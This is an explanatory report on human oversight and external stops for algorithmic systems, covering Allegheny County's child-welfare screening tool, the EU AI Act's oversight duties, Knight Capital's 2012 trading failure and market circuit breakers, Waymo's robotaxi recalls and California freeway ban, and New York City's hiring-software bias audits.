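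The kind of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias comes from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a right answer already exists and the machine may well produce it. People are more likely to distrust an algorithm that predicts how other people will behave, because they expect such predictions to fail sometimes.

Experience probably helped too, because the staff in the study had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started later would do as well. After ten years, many of the county's screeners must have started after the tool was introduced, so a study of newer staff would be more useful now than another analysis of the 2016 fault.

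Staff also need time to review a prediction. They typically spent 30 to 60 minutes on a report in 2019, which is long enough to read a file. In late 2017, staff shortages and a rise in calls overwhelmed the hotline. Screeners began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before they had looked up the records or run the tool. Some reports in the last group received high-risk scores when someone ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. No manager had reported the problem, and the county admits it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It now tracks how long each report waits. An organisation that counted only overrides would have missed these delays, because staff cannot override a score they have not yet generated.

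Staff clearly had the authority to override the score, but using it took effort. Some screeners told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the score or did not want the extra work of disagreeing with it. The county, however, found that its default settings had produced "only minimal additional concurrence", and in 2019 it considered stronger defaults. It said many overrides happened because the children were older and the allegations did not feel like abuse to staff, even though the hospital data showed a real risk of injury. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is working, because some of those supervisors may have been wrong. Others may have judged correctly that a teenager needed help that an abuse investigation would not provide.

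The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners usually did not learn what happened to a family. The rare exceptions were cases where a child had died, when they might hear that someone had been wrong not to investigate. They heard nothing similar about needless investigations, so they had more reason to fear blame for not investigating. It is therefore surprising that supervisors rejected so many high-risk labels. Perhaps a written reason protected them by showing that they had considered the case, but nobody seems to have tested this.

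### Article 14 and the case for distrust

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, Article 14 also covers systems that only advise a person. These duties now begin in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

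*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) criticised the draft Act for demanding effective oversight without saying what would make it effective. The final text requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but it still sets no standard for how often they should catch a wrong one. A bank could satisfy much of the list with a training course and an override button, and its staff might still behave like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

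Laux assumes that overseers will make mistakes. He separates people who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as Allegheny's supervisors, from people who can only correct it afterwards, for example by checking the system's logs. Either group may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and each of the four combinations needs its own remedy. For example, more training will not help a supervisor who knows the score is wrong but fears blame for saying so.

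Laux draws his remedies from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, for instance by limiting terms of office and letting courts review what officials do. He proposes six similar principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. He admits that they cannot guarantee safe systems. They also take time, and a hotline may make more than 80 screening decisions a day, so an agency would have to choose where a second opinion is worth the delay.

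Allegheny County supervisors must justify overriding a high-risk label, and other officials review their justifications. But supervisors don't have to give a reason for accepting the default, which is what someone who has stopped thinking will usually do. Reviewing a random sample of accepted defaults would close that gap. Telling screeners how a sample of their cases turned out would also let them learn from mistakes in both accepting and overriding the default.

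Making the score open to challenge in court would be harder. In 2019 only hotline screeners and their supervisors could see it. Hiding the score from investigators keeps their judgement independent, and a similar argument applies to a judge who may have to decide whether to remove the child. But a parent cannot dispute a score that nobody outside the hotline sees, even if a database query wrongly returned a zero.

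## Trading halts and kill switches: stopping an algorithm from outside

Supervisors at Allegheny County's hotline had time to notice an odd score and reject it, but stock-trading software can make thousands of trades in a few seconds. Markets therefore depend on automatic overrides that people set in advance.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, began trading shares that nobody had ordered. Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm's settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

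The program, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code elsewhere without checking whether Power Peg would still stop. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders and reused Power Peg's old flag to activate it. Any server without the new code would run Power Peg instead.

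| Time | What happened | What might have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth | A second technician checking the work |
| 8:01 a.m., 1 August | An internal system sent the first of 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Treating the e-mails as alerts that someone had to read |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping | Software that compared orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it |
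| Soon after | Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account | An automatic block once the account passed its limit |
| Before about 10:15 a.m. | Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, so Power Peg started there too | A written rule on when to disconnect the system |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders | |

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

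The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit almost at once. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits, so managers had to remember them.

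SMARS was ordinary software, and Knight's engineers could read every line of it. They still took 45 minutes to stop it, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse. They could have disconnected it from the market without knowing what was wrong, but Knight had never told them when to do that, and the SEC found that they had needed clear guidance.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

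### Four layers of control

| Control | Who holds it | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | The broker | An order's price or size, signs of duplication, or total exposure | Rejects the order |
| Kill function | The trading firm | A decision by staff, often after an alert | Cancels orders that nobody has filled yet |
| Price bands | The exchanges jointly | One share's price compared with its recent average | Pauses trading in that share for five minutes |
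| Market-wide halt | The exchanges jointly | The S&P 500 index compared with the previous day's close | Stops all share trading for at least 15 minutes |

The pre-trade limits come from Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A broker with direct access to an exchange must block any order, its own or a customer's, that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

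This rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. Its compliance department had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm met the requirements, but it had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The rule also lets each broker choose its own limits, and a broker that earns money from trading volume has a reason to set them high.

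*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill function. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, and to identify which algorithm and which trader or client was responsible for each. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, considers this essential, particularly when an algorithm does not behave as expected.

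A kill function alone would not have been enough for Knight, because it cancels waiting orders but can't undo completed trades or keep a running program from sending more orders. The EU regulation therefore also requires an automatic throttle, which disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Both the trader and someone independent of the trader must monitor the algorithm, and alerts must appear within five seconds. At Knight's average pace, SMARS would have made about 7,400 trades in those five seconds, so the throttle is more useful than the alerts against that kind of failure.

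The price bands protect against sudden moves in a single share. US exchanges introduced them after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices swung wildly within minutes. According to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which runs the bands, the band for most large companies extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. Most smaller companies have a 10% band, and shares priced at $3 or less have wider ones.

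If a large company's share has averaged $25, nobody can trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the lowest price any seller will accept falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Unless a buyer takes the offer or the seller withdraws it in that time, trading pauses for five minutes. In 2025 this countdown or its equivalent at the upper limit began 97,195 times and led to 10,763 pauses, so about nine in ten countdowns ended without a pause.

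Price bands could easily miss another error like Knight's, because the bands move with the price. A share that falls steadily by 12% over 45 minutes stays close to its five-minute average and may never reach the edge of the band. Knight accounted for more than half the trading in 37 shares whose prices moved by over 10%, but many of the other shares it traded moved much less. The broker's own exposure is a better measure of this kind of error than the market price.

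### What happens when the whole market falls

Under the rules in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), trading stops for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

| Time today | Index | Fall from yesterday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 a.m. | 4,650 | 7% | Trading stops until at least 10:25 |
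| 11:30 a.m. | Recovers to 4,750, then returns to 4,650 | 7% | Trading continues, because the 7% halt can happen only once a day |
| 1:40 p.m. | 4,350 | 13% | Trading stops until at least 1:55 |
| 3:40 p.m. | 4,000 | 20% | The market closes for the day |

If the index had first reached 4,350 at 3:30 p.m., trading would have continued, because the 7% and 13% halts apply only until 3:25. All the percentages are measured from the previous day's close, so after the first halt a further fall of 300 points is enough to trigger the second, although that is only about 6.5% of the index's new level.

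### What the controls measure

All four layers act on orders, prices or exposure, regardless of the reason for selling. They would respond the same way to a coding mistake, a machine-learning model that nobody can explain, or a panicking pension fund manager. This makes them suitable for opaque systems, but they also don't distinguish an error from a sensible reaction to terrible news. A short halt is a reasonable compromise because it gives people time to find out which it is.

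The limits also miss harm caused by orders that are each acceptable on their own. An algorithm might manipulate a share price without sending an unusually large order or exceeding its capital limit. The EU regulation separately requires firms to run automated surveillance for signs of market manipulation, but this surveillance usually leads to an investigation afterwards rather than an immediate stop.

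The EU regulation also requires a firm, before using an algorithm, to have testing methods that ensure the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". Machine learning makes this requirement harder to satisfy. Engineers can check a short set of written rules fairly thoroughly, but they can test a learned model in only a sample of the situations it may encounter. Firms that use such models therefore have more reason to rely on outside limits, which work even when the tests have missed something.

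In August 2026 the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) extended those outside limits by approving price bands for overnight trading. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca were due to begin overnight trading on 6 December, according to The National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). The SEC's order does not mention AI, and the bands apply to every buy or sell order, whether a person or a model sent it.

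The overnight protection is weaker than the daytime one. Bands are generally 20% wide on each side, and at least $3 wide for shares that closed at $1 or more, so a $5 share could fall to $2 before reaching its band. When a share reaches its band, trading pauses only if the exchange where the company is listed decides to halt it, which brings back the delay of a human decision at a time when fewer people are trading. The SEC described the arrangement as a first step, and the exchanges will use data from overnight trading to propose a permanent version.

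### Do halts calm a market?

Texas Public Radio's *How Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work* (2020) reported that the market-wide halt on 9 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, was the first since October 1997. Three more followed by 18 March. On 16 March the S&P 500 fell 7% within one second of the market opening, before most of its stocks had started trading.

In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the exchanges reported on their study of the four halts and concluded that they "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility", without causing harm. There is good evidence that the mechanism worked technically, because more than 9,000 shares stopped trading promptly each time, but weaker evidence that it calmed investors. On three of the four days the index closed more than 7% down, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a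 halt. The US central bank was also announcing emergency measures that week, and the exchanges were assessing their own system, which they wanted to make permanent.

The main argument against halts is the "magnet effect". An investor who needs cash this afternoon may sell when the index is down 6%, because trading halts at 7% and she may then be unable to sell. If enough investors do the same, their selling causes the halt they feared. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare markets with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, prices become much more volatile as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports this.

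Market-wide trading halts worked less well in China in January 2016 than in America in 2020. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts on 4 and 7 January failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. Individual investors dominate the Chinese market, so the result may not apply to markets where institutions do most of the trading.

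These findings are compatible with the American ones, since investors who expect a halt could make it more likely and still be calmed by it once it begins. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, suggests that halting trading at a set level of volatility instead of a set price would reduce the magnet effect. The effect doesn't weaken the case for pre-trade limits, because other investors don't know how close a broker is to its capital limit and so can't rush to sell before the broker reaches it.

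### When an automatic stop is safe

An automatic stop needs a limit on something a machine can measure while there is still time to act. In markets, this can be a price, an order size or an amount of money. Hospitals have some equivalents, such as the maximum dose a drug pump will deliver. But if a diagnostic model misses a tumour on a scan, no measurement crosses a limit at that moment, and the mistake may be discovered only months later.

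The stop also has to be at a point that every action must pass through. A broker can block an order because it has to go through the broker's systems to reach an exchange. Even in the stock market, a halt can leave related trading open for a time. In March 2020 the Chicago futures exchange, CME, halted trading in share-index futures by hand after its staff heard about each stock-market halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. In a hospital, a model's advice may reach patients through dozens of doctors, and switching off the model does not undo what they have already done on its advice.

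Finally, the system must be safe when it stops. An investor still owns the same shares after a 15-minute halt, although she may have badly needed to sell them. A trading firm that shuts down an algorithm can be left more exposed, because the algorithm may have bought one share but not yet sold another to offset the risk. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding positions after a shutdown. Similarly, a hospital that switches off software for detecting deterioration in patients needs nurses ready to take over the checks immediately.

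An algorithm is hardest to stop from outside when it is driving a car. The car's speed and distance from other vehicles are easy to measure, but the software makes its driving decisions on board, where no intermediary can block them as a broker can block a trading order. Cutting the power in the middle lane of a motorway could cause the crash the stop was meant to prevent. The car first has to reach a safe place, and it may need the faulty software to get there, which complicates any emergency order to stop a fleet of robotaxis.

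## Waymo's robotaxis: incident reports, recalls and a ban from the freeway

A regulator can decide beforehand which roads a driverless car may use, so that it doesn't have to stop the car at speed. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from every freeway in the state because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction. The taxis continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

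Waymo had already updated its software that summer to keep the cars out of closed lanes. In late 2025 it had also updated the software to stop them from passing school buses, but they continued to do so. In both cases, regulators learned how well the update had worked from how the cars drove afterwards.

### From a test permit to a revocation

Under rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), ordinary cars need 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. A thousand cars could cover that in a day by driving 50 miles each, so the testing will expose common faults but may easily miss one that appears only at an unusual road closure.

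The company must also submit a safety case, a document that explains how the vehicle works and gives evidence that it is safe. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV can bring in outside experts to evaluate it. Before it grants a commercial permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. Waymo also needed approval from a second state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, to start in San Diego, even after the DMV had widened its permit, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported.

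Once the cars are on the road, California has several ways to respond to trouble.

| Control | Who starts it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Data reports | The company | Report collisions, system failures, stranded cars, hard braking and miles driven |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation | Forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous |
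| First responder's call | Police, fire or ambulance crews | Respond within 30 seconds |
| Emergency geofencing | Local emergency officials | Direct its cars out of the area within two minutes and keep others away |
| Restriction | The DMV | Keep to limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather |
| Suspension or revocation | The DMV | Stop testing or carrying passengers |

Police have been able to issue the notices since 1 July 2026. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the company sends it to the DMV. The DMV therefore relies on the company to hand over evidence against itself, although a company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. It would be safer if the police also sent the DMV a copy.

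An emergency order lets a fire chief clear robotaxis from a street without knowing anything about their software, but it works only if the cars can still drive. Waymo's cars shut down in San Francisco during a power outage, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The rules also require a way for first responders to override the vehicle by hand.

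A restriction is a partial prohibition that lets the system keep operating except in the conditions where it has failed. It disrupts the company and its passengers less than a revocation would, so a regulator can use it sooner and on less evidence. But these powers may not last. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters, a labour union, have vowed to take legal action and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

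### Crash reports and software recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, mostly acts after cars are in use. For nearly a decade it has encouraged companies to submit safety self-assessments, but it does not approve them.

It does require companies to report crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one from Redwood City, California, in May 2026. A Waymo travelling at 23 miles per hour collided with a passenger car that had been waiting in a queue. The report confirms that the automated system was driving and that nobody reported an injury, but the public version leaves out the exact day and the street names. Driving through a closed lane without hitting anything is not a crash, so the reporting requirement would not have revealed the freeway problem.

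Companies must also recall vehicles that have a safety defect. Waymo has pointed out that a software recall announces a repair and does not take the cars off the road, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Because Waymo owns all its cars, it can update the whole fleet within a couple of weeks, without having to persuade thousands of owners to install the update.

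But a company can file a recall before it has a repair. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it away. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. As an interim remedy, it tightened the weather limits on driving and updated the maps. NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo still had to describe the actual remedy in an amended report. Waymo also had to pause service in Texas and Georgia in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. By October it said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

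### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, said at the time that freeway collisions are more severe because of the speed, and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). A year later, construction and police activity led to the cars being banned from freeways.

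Press accounts disagree on some dates and numbers. The spring events below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn events come from Waymo's next filing, 26E086, as described in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents* (a translated Reuters story) and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

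| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates all of them, and starts returning cars to freeways on 25 June |
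| 1 October–6 November | Eight more cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the conditions for freeway driving to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways. All 4,488 vehicles have an interim remedy by this date |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of the 4,488 vehicles, with the full remedy unfinished |

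In the June recall, Waymo wrote that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. These are different faults, because a car with the first may have recognised the work zone and driven in anyway to avoid something else. The federal form has a space for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty.

The update was meant to fix both faults. It made the cars better at recognizing work zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had strayed into a closure. In a version of the report dated 17 June, Waymo had told NHTSA little more than that the cars would perform better around work zones. The public got the fuller description only on 2 July, a week after the first cars had returned to the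 freeways.

The DMV based its November order on two earlier incidents, not on the entries of 9 November. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and on 6 November another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to slow it down. The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones with people and equipment in them.

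To reach that conclusion, the DMV needed to know only that the cars had entered active closures and had done so again after a repair, not which of the two faults was responsible. It acted six days after the Burlingame incident, whereas the fine in the Uber drivers' case took six years.

The DMV could have banned the cars only from freeways with roadworks, but that would have relied on their ability to stay out of closed lanes, which had already failed. Traffic law already required them to stay out. Waymo tried to steer them away from closures on 6 November, but three more drove in three days later. Nobody can list every closure in advance, because police may close a lane after a crash, but freeways are on every map. Like a price limit in a stock market, the freeway ban relies on something easy to check, though it also stops a great deal of harmless driving.

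The order also changed who decides when the cars may return to freeways. According to the June report, Waymo's own committees imposed the restrictions and decided to recall the cars, and Waymo then resumed freeway driving. Now the DMV must first be satisfied that the cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. The order applies only in California, so it does not govern when Waymo resumes the driverless freeway trips it also stopped in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

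Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. Meanwhile, its street service has kept growing. FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that children aged 13 and over can now ride alone in eight cities, and does not mention a return to the freeways.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo drove around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

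BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo told the district that it had fixed the software, but the district then counted at least five more violations.

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025 because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall. But Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymos illegally passed a stopped bus again in January 2026, and that the National Transportation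 Safety Board, which investigates accidents, took up the case.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a past recall worked, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

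That does not prove that the update did nothing, because the cars may have met more stopped buses. The software had been in use for about a year by then, and Waymo had added cars. If the cars met ten times as many stopped buses after the update as before it, they could have passed twice as many illegally at a fifth of the earlier rate per bus. To compare the rates, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period, which Waymo should be able to work out from its driving records.

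Waymo says the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, but a recall is meant to remedy the defect. If cars still start moving while the lights are flashing, the repair is incomplete, even if they do so less often than before or less often than human drivers.

### How to tell whether a repair has worked

Engineers cannot check the repair by reading a written rule, because the system learned to recognise work zones from examples. The developer can replay recordings of the May incidents and confirm that the new version stops at those cones. But the next work zone may have different cones, or a patrol car instead, so a successful replay shows only that the software handles scenes its engineers already knew about.

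The better evidence comes from new closures, and it takes many of them. Suppose a faulty fleet wrongly enters one in every 1,000 closures it meets. Even without a repair, it would have about a 61% chance of handling the next 500 without a mistake. Over 3,000 closures that chance falls to about 5%, so a clean record starts to be useful evidence that the repair worked.

Waymo's published count of autumn entries starts on 1 October, 14 weeks after cars began returning to the freeways. If there were no entries in those 14 weeks, the June repair would have looked successful all summer to a regulator that checked only for further incidents.

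The DMV should therefore ask Waymo how many closures its cars have encountered, as well as how many they have entered. Waymo can collect this evidence with staff behind the wheel, who can take over before a car reaches the workers. But each time someone takes over, Waymo has to estimate what the car would have done next, and it has an interest in a favorable estimate. An outside expert could check a random sample of those estimates. Later software updates can also undo a fix, so the count has to continue after the cars return to the freeway.

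Knowing the cause still helps, because it tells the tester what to try. On the same day as its second freeway recall, Waymo filed another over police hand signals. On 8 May one of its cars had correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and once the junction looked clear the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain an instruction once the person who gave it was out of view. A tester can check for this directly by having someone signal the car to stop, then hiding that person and seeing whether the car waits. Waymo's account of the freeway fault leaves two possible causes and doesn't indicate which to test first.

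Even this well-understood fault took six months to fix across the fleet. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the updates began in mid-September, and Waymo finished them on 6 November.

### Safer on average, and still banned

Waymo's main defence is its overall record. It says its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury. It has called the November freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" that injured nobody, and it told reporters the two recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

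The percentages are Waymo's own, but outside observers broadly agree that the cars are safe on average. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says the data show that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, but he adds that they often cannot understand context. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the firmer approach and called the incidents concerning.

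It is hard to accept that the entries were "isolated", because Waymo's two filings describe 24 of them in eight months, including 11 after a repair meant to prevent them. The lack of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if one entry in ten led to a collision, there would be about a 31% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries, assuming each was independent of the others.

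A very good average can also hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. In the invented example below, robotaxis have 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers on streets and open freeways, but ten times as many in freeway work zones.

| Where | Miles | Serious crashes with human drivers | Serious crashes with robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 90 million | 90 | 7.2 |
| Open freeway | 9.9 million | 9.9 | 0.8 |
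| Freeway work zones | 0.1 million | 0.5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 million | 100.4 | 13 |

The robotaxis still have 87% fewer serious crashes overall, because work zones make up only a thousandth of the miles. Waymo's real average is probably even less informative about freeways, since Waymo only opened freeway rides to the general public in late 2025 and most of its record likely comes from streets.

The same table also suggests that the ban could increase serious crashes. If every passenger switched to a human driver on the same freeways, serious crashes on those miles would rise from 5.8 to 10.4. If the robotaxis instead made the same trips on city streets, with no extra distance, serious crashes would fall to about 0.8. The effect of a ban therefore depends partly on what passengers do instead. A robotaxi that avoids freeways can be slow, and Koopman told The New York Times that riding to San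 Francisco airport on surface streets was "not a lot of fun". Some passengers will surely switch to human drivers for this reason.

The ban still seems justified, at least for a while. The real figure for work zones is unknown, and one car hitting a road crew at speed could kill several people who never chose to ride in it. The restriction is also reversible and leaves most of Waymo's business running, unlike an order to withdraw a whole system, such as the one against the language model Claude Fable 5. Airport trips are valuable to Waymo, so it has a strong reason to produce the evidence the DMV wants. But the DMV should say how much evidence would be enough, or a temporary restriction could continue indefinitely without anyone having to defend it.

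### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them continuously and report serious incidents to the national authority. Under Article 72, developers must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. Article 73 gives them up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act largely leaves road vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-approval law, so these articles would apply to the invented housing office's model but not directly to a robotaxi. The Act also defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A dangerous error that hurts nobody, like driving through a closed lane past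 a road crew, would probably stay in the developer's monitoring data unless an authority asked for it. California's police notices can reach the DMV even when nobody is hurt, so they are better suited to catching this kind of fault early.

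## New York City's hiring algorithm audits

A rejected job applicant can't see whether hiring software tends to score women or Black applicants lower. Detecting such a pattern requires results for many applicants, which the employer or its software vendor holds. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, therefore requires employers that use such software to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary.

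New York City's law was the first anywhere to require audits of commercial hiring software. Auditors can do the calculation it prescribes on any model, even one they cannot inspect. But researchers have found few published audits, and a state review concluded that the city had missed most of the apparent problems in the audits the city checked.

### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or classify candidates for jobs or promotions. It applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The law also covers screening, so an employer that uses a tool to sort CVs may have to comply even if managers make the final choice.

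The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed requirements. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the number of applicants and the results for each group.

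Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that they will use it and what it assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. Employers don't have to offer one, so an applicant who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere.

### How the impact ratio works

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In this invented example, a tool chooses whom to interview.

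| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Invited to interview | 100 | 54 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 36% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.72 |

US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, to treat a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. Here, six more invitations to women would have raised their ratio from 0.72 to 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer complies by publishing the 0.72.

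The auditor has to calculate these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. If a tool only produces scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it.

The auditor can do all of this without the model's code, weights or even black-box access, because the records of past applications already show whom the tool selected. This helps because most employers rent their hiring software and could not let an auditor inspect its internals.

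### What the ratio cannot detect

A tool that predicts nothing can easily pass the audit. If the tool in the example ignored the CVs and picked 40% of each group by lottery, it would invite 80 men and 60 women, and both groups would have a ratio of 1.00. The published audit would look excellent even though the employer was turning away good candidates at random. A low ratio also does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in a qualification that the job requires.

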